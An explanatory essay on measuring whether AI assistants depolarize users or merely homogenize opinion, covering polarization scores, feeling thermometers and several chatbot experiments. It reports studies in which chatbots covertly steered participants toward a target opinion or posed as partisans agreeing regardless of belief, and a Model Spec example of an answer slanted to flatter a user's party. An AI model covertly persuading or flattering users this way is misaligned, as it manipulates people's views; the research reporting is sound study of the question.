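# Measuring whether an AI assistant depolarizes its users or only narrows the range of their opinions

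## What it means for an assistant to depolarize its users

Political polarization is the division of a public into opposing camps, and researchers measure at least two kinds. Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on a policy question, especially between political camps, as when one party's voters want much more immigration and the other's want much less. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own camp than toward the opposing one. Either can occur without the other. Two neighbours may disagree completely about a tax and get on well, and supporters of two parties with nearly identical programmes may detest each other.

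People discuss politics with AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and researchers have begun to test whether these conversations bring opposing camps together. They usually report the result as a depolarization score, meaning any single number whose fall counts as reduced polarization. This number can fall for quite different reasons. The camps may have become less hostile or moved closer on policy, people may have dropped a false factual belief, or everyone may have drifted toward one view, perhaps the assistant's.

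Homogenization is a loss of variety in opinions, including variety within each camp, regardless of what happens to the gap between camps. Informed convergence means that opinions move closer because people learned facts or weighed reasons, not because they copied one source. One episode can be both, since homogenization describes a pattern of answers and informed convergence describes how people arrived at them. For example, if a city publishes its accounts and residents who had guessed wildly at the deficit now all give roughly the right figure, their answers vary less because they are better informed.

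Researchers use these terms more loosely than this. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of how opinions form and change in populations, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) separate dispersion (how spread out opinions are) from extremeness (how far they lie from a neutral point) and from differences between groups such as parties. They note that psychologists often use "polarization" to mean that opinions have become more extreme, whereas most political scientists now do not. Scholars agree that polarization is highest when two equal groups, each united, sit at opposite ends of the scale, and lowest when everybody holds the same opinion. Starnini and colleagues find no agreed ranking for the distributions in between, and doubt that any single number will settle how to rank them.

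That agreed minimum is a problem because a population with a single opinion gets the best possible score on any measure consistent with it, however the population came to hold that opinion.

### The basic experiment

In most experiments on the question, researchers ask participants about a policy, have them talk with an assistant, and ask again. Participants answer on a numbered scale. The European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey, uses an eleven-point scale from 0 to 10 for many attitudes. In its question on the European Union, which Starnini and colleagues give as an example, 0 means that unification has already gone too far, 10 means that it should go further, and 5 is the midpoint.

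The change between the two answers proves little by itself. People seldom answer a question exactly the same way twice, and someone who hastily chose 10 the first time can only move down. Answers near the ends of a scale therefore tend to drift inward on a second asking, even if nothing happened in between, which looks just like depolarization. To allow for this drift, researchers randomly assign participants to the political conversation or to a control group, which might chat with the same assistant about cooking. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so both should show the same drift. If answers move toward the midpoint by an average of 1.0 point among those who discussed politics and 0.3 points in the control group, the estimated effect of the political conversation is 0.7 points.

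Two common summaries of the answers are the mean and the variance. The mean is the average answer and gives the position of the group as a whole. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from the mean, and it is larger the more people differ. The answers 4, 5 and 6 have the same mean as the answers 0, 5 and 10, but their variance is about 0.7 rather than about 16.7.

Researchers using this design assign individuals to conversations, but variety of opinion is a property of a group. If a woman moves from 8 to 7, her two answers show that she changed her mind a little. They can't show whether opinion in general became more uniform, because that depends on how everyone else's answers changed. Starnini and colleagues point out more generally that consensus and polarization exist only at the level of a population. An evaluation of homogenization therefore has to compare the whole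 spread of answers in the conversation group with the whole spread in the control group, rather than average the individual changes.

### Eight people on a scale from 0 to 10

A small invented example shows how badly a score can mislead. Eight people answer a policy question before and after talking with an assistant. The four in camp A start at 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the four in camp B start at 6, 8, 8 and 10.

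Two common depolarization scores are the camp gap and the midpoint distance. The camp gap is the difference between the average positions of the two camps. Camp A averages 2 and camp B averages 8, so the gap is 6. The midpoint distance is the average absolute distance of people's answers from the centre of the scale, which is 5. The distances are 5, 3, 3 and 1 in camp A and 1, 3, 3 and 5 in camp B, so the average is 3.

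The table shows two possible outcomes of the conversations. Its last column gives the within-camp variance, which is how much members of the same camp differ from one another.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Camp gap | Midpoint distance | Within-camp variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 6, 8, 8, 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Outcome 1 | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 5, 7, 7, 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

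In outcome 1, everyone moves one point toward the other side, and the members of each camp differ from one another as much as before. In outcome 2, all disagreement within each camp disappears. The camp gap falls from 6 to 4 and the midpoint distance from 3 to 2 in both cases, so these two scores alone can't distinguish the outcomes.

Before the conversations, the most moderate member of camp A answered 4 and the most moderate member of camp B answered 6. In outcome 1, both answer 5 afterward. In outcome 2, they answer 3 and 7, so the two people best placed to find common ground end up twice as far apart, even though both scores improve.

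The mean and variance of all eight answers can also mislead. The mean is 5 before and after in both outcomes, so an experimenter who looked only for a shift in average opinion would conclude that the assistant had no effect. The variance starts at 11 and falls to 6 in outcome 1 and to 4 in outcome 2, so anyone who reads a lower variance as success will prefer outcome 2, in which the camps have become uniform. Splitting the variance into a part between camps and a part within them can expose this error.

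Outcome 2 could come about if an assistant guesses each user's politics and gives every member of a camp the same mild version of that camp's position. A different assistant might give all eight people the same answer, 5, and persuade them all. The camp gap and the midpoint distance would then both be 0, their best possible values.

Outcome 1 isn't necessarily healthy, because the numbers measure where people ended up but not why. Everyone in outcome 1 might have moved a point out of politeness to a fluent program, and the people in outcome 2 might have learned something that made both the hard-line and the moderate positions in their camp untenable. But the example does show that the camp gap and the midpoint distance aren't enough on their own to call a group "depolarized".

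### Many users, few assistants

Before AI, people worried that newspapers, schools and television would make opinions uniform. Assistants renew that worry because a few systems talk with a very large public. Suppose a million people each receive advice from a different friend, and each piece of advice shifts the listener by 0.2 points on the scale, up or down at random. The shifts almost cancel, and average opinion typically moves by about 0.0002 points (0.2 divided by the square root of a million). If the same million people consult one assistant that shifts each of them by 0.2 points in the same direction, average opinion moves by the full 0.2 points, though no single user would notice a change of that size.

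An assistant that shifts every user's opinion by the same amount in the same direction leaves the variety of opinions unchanged, but one that pulls users toward a common position reduces it. If every user moves a tenth of the way to that position, the difference between any two users shrinks by a tenth. Whether real assistants exert a common pull is an empirical question, and it depends partly on how similar their responses to different people are.

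Anthropic treats the risk as a reason for restraint. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), published in January, presents the constitution as a description of the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and as a direct part of training. In *Claude's Constitution*, as the text stood in June 2026, Anthropic reasons that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company wants Claude to favour approaches that help people reason and evaluate evidence, and to avoid results such as "a homogenization of views" and excessive dependence on AI. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own opinions. Claude may still share a view or call a false claim false, which leaves room for users' views to converge because they are better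 informed.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the Spec around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases that value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision removed most of its detailed style guidance but kept a default of objectivity, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026). Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it.

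*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reproduces an example directly relevant to outcome 2. A user who once described herself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of federal agencies. The approved answer gives the views of the decision's supporters and its critics. The answer marked as bad slants toward her party without telling her. An assistant that did this for users of both parties would give each user their own party's standard line, which is one way to make opinions within a party uniform.

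In March 2026, before the rewrite, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, partly because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. By that reasoning, an assistant should not try to reconcile its users with their opponents unless someone with the authority to request this has done so.

These are statements of intent. Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* records OpenAI telling reporters much the same about its current models and the Spec. The OpenAI passages quoted here are about protecting the individual user's judgment in a conversation, while Anthropic's passage also covers society. An assistant could respect every user's right to decide, give each a balanced and accurate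 answer, and still leave the public with fewer distinct opinions because millions of people had started from the same summary of the arguments. Evaluators would not detect this narrowing by checking one conversation at a time.

### Whether convergence is worth wanting

Some people regard less polarization as good in itself. Their case is easy to make for hostility, because contempt between citizens is unpleasant and makes it harder for the losers of an election to accept the result, or for representatives to bargain with people whom their own voters despise. A narrower gap on policy also means that more people can live with the laws that pass, and that a change of government is less likely to reverse them all. Someone who holds this view might count both outcomes for the eight people as gains and consider the loss of variety in outcome 2 acceptable.

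One objection is that the middle of a scale is not necessarily the right position. If a pollster in 1850 had asked Americans to place themselves between 0 (keep slavery) and 10 (abolish it), a general move toward 5 would have reduced polarization on every score discussed so far, but it would have required abolitionists to weaken their opposition to slavery. Camps can be far apart because one is mistaken or because their interests conflict.

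John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of dissent. Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, and that more often it holds part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even when it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the correct view as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it. Mill was attacking the silencing of opinion by law and social pressure, and an assistant silences nobody by answering questions, but his reasons apply however dissent disappears. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved and counted this as progress, though he wanted teachers to find some substitute for the missing opponent. An assistant might serve as that substitute by putting the best opposing case to its users.

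The philosopher Kevin Zollman made a related argument mathematically in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). He models a community of scientists who choose between two methods without knowing which succeeds more often. Each scientist tries whichever method currently looks better, shares the results with colleagues, and updates their beliefs. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If everyone sees the same results at once, everyone may drop that method, and then no one produces the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. When results spread slowly, or scientists start with stubborn convictions, some people keep working on the less popular method for longer, and the community settles on the better one more often. Combining slow communication with great stubbornness removes the benefit, because the community then fails to settle in reasonable time.

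Zollman's model does not support a general preference for disagreement. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that limiting communication helps only in a restricted range of cases, chiefly where the better method is hard to identify. Many political questions also differ from the ones Zollman modeled because they depend on values, and further trials would not reveal a best option. The argument applies best to disputes over what a policy will achieve, where cities or states that try different policies produce evidence for one another.

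Mill and Zollman give no reason to preserve hostility, and little in the case for reconciliation requires members of a camp to think alike. Someone persuaded by both sides could therefore welcome outcome 1. The dispute is over outcome 2 and how soon a public should settle. In Zollman's model, disagreement is useful while evidence is still coming in and wasteful once the evidence is decisive. Researchers who measure opinions only once, minutes after a conversation, cannot tell whether the variety that disappeared was still useful.

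## Feeling thermometers and other measures of hostility between camps

The usual measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which respondents rate how warmly they feel toward a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Respondents rate both camps, and the researcher subtracts each person's rating of the opposing camp from their rating of their own. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a score of 60. The sample's score is the average of these differences.

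The subtraction corrects for differences in how people use the scale. Some people give everyone high ratings and others give everyone low ones, so a 50 for the other party can mean dislike from one person and approval from another. Someone who rates their own party 90 and the other 70 gets the same score, 20, as someone who rates them 50 and 30, which is right if both favour their own party equally.

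The *Election 2024 Report* found that after that year's US election, Democrats rated other Democrats at 75.9 on average, while Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3. Where there are many parties, researchers must also decide which rival's rating to subtract. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a nine-country study from 2026 that used the party each respondent liked least, so a voter who gave their own party 90 and their least-liked party 10 would score 80. If the same voter gave two other parties 50 each, subtracting the average rating of all three rivals would give a score of about 53.

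### Two ways for the score to fall

Suppose the person who answered 80 and 20 talks with an assistant and then answers 80 and 40. Her score falls from 60 to 40 because she likes her opponents better. If she instead answers 60 and 20, her score also falls to 40, but only because she likes her own party less. A person who comes to loathe both parties and answers 0 and 0 gets the same score as someone who likes both equally.

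Both routes appeared in one experiment by Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They suspected that political conversations soften people mainly when the other speaker breaks the expected link between party and opinion. In September 2025 they asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue, state their position and discuss it with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for up to four exchanges. They instructed the chatbot to pose as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other party and, independently, to agree or disagree with the participant, which made four kinds of conversation. They used agreement from one's own party as the baseline because they regard it as the normal state of political discussion.

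The average thermometer score before the conversations was 47.5. Participants who met a member of the other party who agreed with them finished 5.29 points below the baseline group, and warmer feelings toward the other party accounted for 4.27 of those points. Participants who met a member of their own party who disagreed with them finished 3.12 points below the baseline group, and cooler feelings toward their own party accounted for 2.28. The totals alone don't show that the two reductions came mostly from different changes in feeling. Disagreement from their own side lowered the score among Democrats but had no statistically significant effect among Republicans.

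These differences are relative to a friendly chat with an ally, and the experiment had no group that talked about something other than politics. If a few minutes of agreement from a fellow Democrat make a Democrat like Democrats more, part of the measured "cooling" is warming in the comparison group.

Participants who met a disagreeing opponent also finished about 3 points below the baseline, mostly because they felt warmer toward the other party. This is odd under a theory that attributes the effect to surprise, since people expect opponents to disagree. The effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues kept only the participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and they suspect that their instruction to stay civil produced some of it.

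None of the conversations measurably moderated or hardened people's positions on the issue they discussed, so measuring only policy opinions would not have detected the change in feeling.

### Whom people have in mind

A rating of "the Republican Party" might reflect feelings about its leaders, its activists or its ordinary voters. In *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization?* (2019), James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky found that people asked about the other party tend to think of its politicians rather than its voters, and that they feel colder toward the politicians. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022), in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, add that vague questions encourage people to rely on inaccurate stereotypes of the other side, so surveys exaggerate how much partisans dislike one another. A ten-country study, *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective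 Polarization across Countries?* (2023), found that feelings toward opposing parties and toward their supporters are correlated, but much more strongly in some countries than in others.

In an experiment with an assistant, a user's rating of the other party can rise because he feels warmer toward the same people or because he is picturing different people. Suppose a man pictures a shouting senator when he first rates the party and a reasonable neighbour when he rates it again after a civil conversation. His rating rises even if his opinions of the senator and the neighbour have not changed. One might still welcome the rise, since most supporters of a party are not senators. Naming the target precisely ("ordinary people who vote Republican") reduces the ambiguity.

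Instead of using party labels, some researchers ask about people who hold a very different opinion on the issue under discussion. This suits an experiment on an issue like gun laws, where opponents may belong to the same party. Others ask about perceived moral similarity, which is how far respondents think the other camp shares their basic moral values. The answers may differ from thermometer ratings, because people can like a colleague whose values seem very different from their own.

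Participants can answer all of these questions politely without giving up any money. In a dictator game, the participant receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another person, who has no say in the matter. If people give less to a stranger from the other camp than to one from their own, the difference is the amount they withhold because of the stranger's politics. But someone who always splits money evenly out of a sense of fairness will show no hostility in the game, however much they despise the recipient.

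### Blunt and receptive chatbots

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel had participants rate an opponent on an issue, described as "a person who would disagree" with them, on a feeling thermometer and on six traits such as selfishness and intelligence. Participants did not rate people who agreed with them, so cooling toward their own side can't improve the result. But without a second rating to subtract, a good mood that makes someone rate everybody higher can improve it.

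Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants gave their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They then discussed the issue on which their view was most extreme with a GPT-4o-mini bot, knowing it was an AI. Every political bot argued against the participant's view. One was blunt, while another used receptive language, hedging its claims and acknowledging the participant's points. A third was receptive and also practised active listening, which in text mostly meant asking questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters, to check whether any agreeable conversation makes people feel kinder. The second experiment left out the bot that was receptive without active listening.

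In the pooled data from both experiments, participants who talked with the listening bot warmed toward people who disagreed with them more than the firefighter group did (Cohen's *d* = 0.23) and more than the blunt bot group did (*d* = 0.55). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

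The larger number seems to arise partly because the blunt bot made people colder. In the first experiment, the bot that was receptive but did not practise active listening left people no warmer than the firefighter chat did (*d* = −0.01), yet it was 0.55 ahead of the blunt bot. On the trait ratings, however, the listening bot was ahead of both the firefighter chat and the blunt bot by 0.31, which implies that blunt argument did little harm. The two measures of feeling toward the same imagined person therefore give conflicting evidence on whether an abrasive assistant increases hostility.

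Positions moved differently from feelings. Participants' views became less extreme after the listening bot (*d* = 0.27 against the firefighter group) and after the blunt one (*d* = 0.28), with no reliable difference between the two. The counterarguments seem to have softened opinions whatever their tone, while the tone determined how people felt about those who disagreed. An evaluator who measured only opinions would miss that one of the bots seems to have left its users colder toward their fellow citizens, judging by their thermometer ratings.

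Hruschka and Appel do not recommend such bots for every dispute. They chose issues on which they thought compromise would serve democracy, and they do not think it worthwhile to depolarize a debate where one side's position is racist, sexist or homophobic.

### Arguing for one's own side or for the other

A chatbot can supply the counterarguments, or people can produce them themselves, as students do when asked to play devil's advocate. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*. They assigned 469 Americans to argue either for or against their own view with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1, which took the opposite side. Another 58 people wrote an essay without AI.

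Their measure of hostility, "affective differentiation", is the difference between how favourably a person evaluates their own group and the opposing one. It comes from a psychological model of stereotypes rather than a feeling thermometer, but the subtraction is the same, so a lower value can again result from a less favourable view of one's own group or a more favourable view of the opposing one.

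People who argued for their own view with the chatbot became less hostile than those who argued against it (*d* = 0.21), although classroom research had led Zhu and colleagues to expect more from playing devil's advocate. A likely reason is that people arguing for their own view heard the chatbot make a fluent case for the other side, whereas the devil's advocates heard it defend what they already believed. Arguing for one's own side with the chatbot also reduced hostility somewhat more than writing an essay for that side (*d* = 0.33), but with so few essay writers, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

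For opinions, the study counted any movement toward the opposing side as depolarization. On a scale from 0 to 10, a person who moves from 2 to 8 counts as having depolarized by six points, although she is as far from the middle as before. If everyone switched sides this way, the camps would remain just as far apart. This outcome therefore measures persuasion, and people who argued for their own view were more persuaded (*d* = 0.20).

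Zhu and colleagues estimate that changed opinions could account for only 15 percent of the advantage in reduced hostility. This estimate is fragile because the researchers randomly assigned the conversations but not the opinion changes that followed. Still, it fits with the expectations experiment, in which hostility fell while positions stayed the same. It suggests that most of the effect came from something other than agreement, perhaps from hearing the other side's case presented pleasantly.

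### How long the warmth lasts

Researchers in this field first used AI to mediate conversations between people rather than to converse with them. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had them talk online in October 2022. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested ways for one person to reword messages before sending them. The suggestions restated the partner's point, affirmed that it was a legitimate view to hold, or made the message more polite, without changing the message's political content. Participants could ignore the suggestions but accepted about two thirds of them.

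Argyle and colleagues' main political outcome was democratic reciprocity, the willingness to grant opponents the same right to express and advocate their views that one wants for oneself. They measured it with statements such as "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation." Among the 1,574 participants, partners of people who received at least one suggestion from the assistant scored 2.5 percentage points higher than the control group, and those whose conversations included all four suggestions scored about 6 points higher. The study did not aim to change anyone's views on guns, and it found no sign that the assistant did so. Democratic reciprocity requires less warmth than a high thermometer rating does, since one can respect an opponent's right to speak while feeling cold toward them.

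Argyle and colleagues contacted their participants again nearly three months later and found no evidence that the effects had persisted. Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again after at least four weeks, in what looked like an unrelated study, and the differences in warmth were gone. In the experiment on arguing for and against one's own view, hostility had rebounded by the start of a second session two weeks later. But that session used a new topic, and people were evaluating new opponents, so the rebound may mean that warmth toward one group did not carry over to another.

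When thermometer ratings rise just after a conversation but the gain is gone a month later, the warmth may have been real but brief, or participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped for and answered accordingly. Kim and colleagues argue that guessing is unlikely to explain their results, because all their participants did the same task and would have had to work out which combination of party and opinion was supposed to help. They don't rule it out, and they treat their immediate estimates as upper limits on lasting change. All of these participants had only one or two conversations, whereas an assistant's regular users have hundreds. We don't know whether repeated conversations would make the warmth last or would lose their effect as the novelty fades.

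### Whether warmer feelings change anything else

*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) doubts the claim behind much of the worry about affective polarization, that people who hate the other party will excuse undemocratic behaviour by their own. If they do, a better thermometer reading would be an early sign of a healthier democracy. But people who vote or judge a politician also consider the economy, the candidates and their own policy views, and their general feelings about the parties might add little.

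They tested the idea by changing Americans' feelings and observing the effects. In four of their five experiments, participants were the recipients in a trust game. The other player receives money and may send some of it to the recipient, the researchers triple that amount, and the recipient decides how much to return. Over three rounds, some participants were paired with supposed members of the other party who sent them a large share of the money, and the rest with supposed members who sent nothing.

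Being trusted by opponents made participants much warmer toward the other party and more comfortable with the idea of dealing with its members. Broockman and colleagues estimated that the change in feeling across their experiments was equivalent to reversing three decades of rising hostility. Yet the warmer participants were no more supportive of democratic norms, no more open to bipartisanship and no less loyal to their own party's legislators. Participants also saw how their actual member of Congress had voted, and warmer feelings did not change how they judged those votes.

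Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, reached a similar result with different methods. Scientific American reported that the study followed 8,385 people. Some thought about a friend from the other party, and others were shown that they had exaggerated that party's views. Both exercises reduced hostility, but neither reduced antidemocratic attitudes, which included support for political violence and willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates.

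The nine-country study from 2026 is the main reply. Lars Erik Berntzen and his colleagues told a third of their participants that research finds that people across political divides have much in common, and asked them to name at least three similarities. Where the exercise worked, it reduced hostility by 3 to 10 points. Participants also became less willing to discriminate against opponents, more supportive of democratic principles and more willing to compromise. Berntzen concludes that hostility does cause intolerance, and that American research has misled the field.

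The exercise had no effect in the United States. According to the University of Bergen, Berntzen suggests that hostility there may be too high for an experiment to reduce, so American studies can't show that hostility is harmless. This would explain his own American result but not that of Broockman and colleagues, whose trust game greatly reduced hostility in the United States and still did not change democratic attitudes. In Europe, thinking of three things they share with opponents might have made people more tolerant directly, with warmer feelings as a separate effect rather than the cause.

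The American experiments also have gaps. Broockman and colleagues changed participants' feelings toward the other party but not toward their own, and mostly lowered hostility rather than raising it. They also measured only immediate effects, and three rounds of a game might not undo the damage done by years of growing hostility.

Short treatments can change democratic attitudes. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, by Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu, compared the treatments on both outcomes. Many reduced animosity, and some reduced support for undemocratic practices, according to the Niskanen Center's *How to reduce partisan animosity*, an interview with Robb Willer, one of the researchers. A treatment that reduces animosity may not reduce support for undemocratic practices, so an evaluator who cares about democratic attitudes has to ask about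 them separately.

Reporting only hostility can miss a change in support for democratic norms. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, arguing for one's own view with the chatbot reduced hostility the most, but it also lowered support for democratic norms relative to writing an essay (*d* = 0.35). This result is not very alarming, because the essay group was small, 44 percent of all initial answers were already at the top of the scale and could not rise, and people who returned for the second session showed no significant net change over the whole study.

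### Warmth, variety and truth

A feeling thermometer can show that people feel better about opponents with whom they still disagree. This matters because it is a large part of what people want from reconciliation, and measures of policy positions cannot detect it. To support the claim, a researcher needs the ratings of both camps as well as the difference between them, a separate question about policy, and a follow-up some weeks later.

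The same reading can accompany any change in the variety of opinion. Suppose the eight people in the earlier example all go from rating their own camp 80 and the other 20 to rating them 80 and 40. The average score falls by the same amount whether they have kept their positions or all disagreement within each camp has disappeared.

Answers to questions about "a person who would disagree" are also harder to interpret because the imagined person can change when the respondent's own opinion does. A woman at 10 on gun regulation may picture someone at 0. If an assistant moves her to 6, she may instead picture someone at 4, who is easier to like. Her warmer rating would then result from her own change of opinion and would not be evidence that she has become more tolerant of people at 0.

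People can also feel warmer toward the other party because they misjudge its views. Kim and colleagues asked participants to place each party's position on their chosen issue on a scale from 0 to 100. After talking with a chatbot playing a member of the other party who agreed with them, people placed that party 11.3 points closer to themselves than the baseline group did. But the chatbot was instructed to agree whatever the participant believed, so a Republican who wanted higher tariffs and one who wanted lower tariffs would each have met a Democrat who shared their view.

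People often exaggerate how extreme and uniform their opponents are, so the new estimates may have been closer to the truth, but they may also have overshot it. Thermometer ratings will rise in either case, so only comparing the estimates with what the party's supporters actually think can show which happened.

At least a month after talking with a chatbot that played a disagreeing member of their own party, participants still placed that party 3.9 points further from their own position than the baseline group did. They no longer felt measurably cooler toward the party, so a feeling thermometer alone would have missed this lasting effect. They may have learned that their party contains more opinions than they had assumed, or they may have inferred too much from the chatbot's role-play.

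## Distance from the midpoint and distance between camps

The midpoint distance and the camp gap are the two simplest scores for issue polarization. On a scale from 1 to 7, the midpoint is 4, so a person who answers *x* has a midpoint distance of |*x* − 4|. The average ranges from 0 (everyone answers 4) to 3 (everyone answers 1 or 7). The camp gap is the difference between the camps' average answers. Calculating it requires a rule for sorting people into camps, but no midpoint.

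In the example of the eight people, the two scores fell together because the camps were equally large and nobody crossed the midpoint. Under those conditions, the gap is always twice the midpoint distance. Real camps overlap, and then the scores don't always move together. Suppose everyone in one party answers 5 and everyone in the other answers 7, so that both scores equal 2. If they all move down two points, to 3 and 5, the midpoint distance halves to 1, but the gap is still 2 because the parties are no closer together. If the first party instead joins the second at 7, the gap falls to 0, its best value, while the midpoint distance rises to 3, its worst.

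The camp gap falls when the parties move closer together anywhere on the scale, while the midpoint distance falls only when answers move toward the centre. The gap is also 0 when half of each party answers 1 and the other half answers 7. The public is then sharply divided, though not by party, and only the midpoint distance shows this. Neither score changes when one person moves from 3 to 5 and another in the same camp moves from 5 to 3.

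### An assistant with a target

Johannes Walter, an economist at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, used both scores in two trials of a chatbot built to moderate people's opinions (*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, 2025). He recruited Americans through Prolific, an online panel, with quotas to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. He registered his hypotheses and outcome measures in advance.

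The first trial, in December 2024, asked 811 people what the next US administration should do about aid to Ukraine. The answers ran from 1 (stop any support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), and 4 meant keeping the current level of support. Participants then had up to six minutes with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was given no information about them except their answer. In the treatment group, Walter's hidden instructions were to bring the participant to option 4 or, if the person resisted, at least from 7 to 6 or from 1 to 2. The instructions included fact-checked arguments for each direction and required the bot to make clear that it considered the moderate position best. In the control group, a second bot discussed Ukraine without trying to change the participant's position. Everyone then described a favourite holiday, as a distraction, before answering the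 question again.

Midpoint distance fell by 0.39 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, after adjustment for demographics. The standard error was 0.068, so the data are compatible with effects between roughly 0.26 and 0.52. The table gives the unadjusted averages. The midpoint distances come from Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), which contains a later version of the study.

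| | Control, before | Control, after | Treatment, before | Treatment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint distance | 2.05 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 1.60 |
| Average liberal answer | 4.77 | 4.83 | 4.70 | 4.53 |
| Average conservative answer | 2.97 | 2.99 | 2.84 | 2.95 |
| Camp gap | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.86 | 1.58 |

The liberal-conservative gap narrowed by 0.28 points in the treatment group, or 15 percent, and widened by 0.04 in the control group. Walter recalculated the difference of 0.32 on 10,000 random resamples of his data and got a 95 percent interval of 0.08 to 0.55, so the narrowing is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

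The averages also imply that many participants held the opinion more typical of the other camp. If every liberal had started above 4 and every conservative below it, the gap in the treatment group would have been about 4.1, roughly twice the midpoint distance, but it was 1.86. When a conservative who wants much more aid drops from 6 to 4, the midpoint distance falls but the gap widens, because the conservative average moves further from the liberal one. This is one reason the gap fell by only 0.28 when the midpoint distance fell by 0.44. If the camps had been perfectly sorted, the gap would have fallen by about 0.88.

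The 0.39-point change is an average. In the treatment group, 62 percent gave the same answer as before, 33 percent moved closer to 4, and 5 percent moved further away. In the control group, 84 percent did not move, 9 percent moved closer, and 7 percent moved away. Since a third of the treatment group produced nearly all of the change, those who moved closer must have moved about one and a half points each on average. Participants at the two ends of the scale were about equally likely to move the three steps to 4.

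On Walter's third registered measure, the full distributions of answers after the chat differed between the groups (*p* = 0.006). This test can detect any kind of difference between distributions, including greater polarization, so it adds little to the two distances as evidence of whether polarization fell.

### Feelings, certainty and a month's delay

After the chat, the groups did not differ in how warmly they rated people with a very different opinion on Ukraine on a feeling thermometer, or in whether they thought these people shared their moral values. But the treatment group reported understanding these people better and was slightly less certain of its own opinion.

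These comparisons use the answers given after the chat, and the groups started at different levels. The treatment group began 2.7 points colder on the thermometer and 2.5 points higher on understanding. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the first could hide a little warming and the second could explain some of the apparent gain in understanding. The result for feelings is better read as "no clear change" than as evidence that the bot didn't affect feelings.

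In January 2025, Walter invited the participants to what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name, a new layout and filler questions. They answered the Ukraine question again, on average 29 days after the first study. The treatment group was still closer to the midpoint, at a distance of about 1.6 compared with 1.8 for the control group (*p* = 0.032). The difference had shrunk by about half because the control group had moved inward, rather than the treatment group drifting back. Walter checked whether the less polarized control participants had been more willing to return, and found that the original effect was almost the same among those who returned as in the full sample.

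The disguise is also part of his response to the concern that people changed their answers to please the experimenter. He adds that the immediate effect (*d* = 0.42) was about three times the size that such pressure typically produces in economic experiments, and that participants had no obvious "right" answer to give. The last argument is weak for the treatment group, because the bot had instructions to pick the best answer and tell them. The follow-up is better evidence, since few people would still give a polite answer a month later in a survey they did not connect with the bot.

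Walter also let participants act on their opinions. They could open a newspaper article on the war, or copy a ready-made message and follow a link to contact their representative in Congress. Too few did either for the trial to show a difference in behaviour.

### Where "20 percentage points" comes from

The paper's abstract states that AI reduced polarization by 20 percentage points. The dissertation calculates this figure from the average distance from the midpoint after the chat, which was 2.00 in the control group and 1.60 in the treatment group. The difference of 0.40, divided by 2.00, is 0.20.

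That is a reduction of 20 percent. The dissertation calls it that where it derives the figure, but its abstract gives it in percentage points. A percentage point is a difference between two percentages, and a distance on a seven-point scale is not a percentage. Dividing the distances by their maximum of 3 would convert them to percentages. Polarization would then be 67 percent of its maximum in the control group and 53 percent in the treatment group, a difference of 13 percentage points. A reader could easily take the abstract's phrase to mean that a fifth of the participants stopped being polarized, which the number does not measure.

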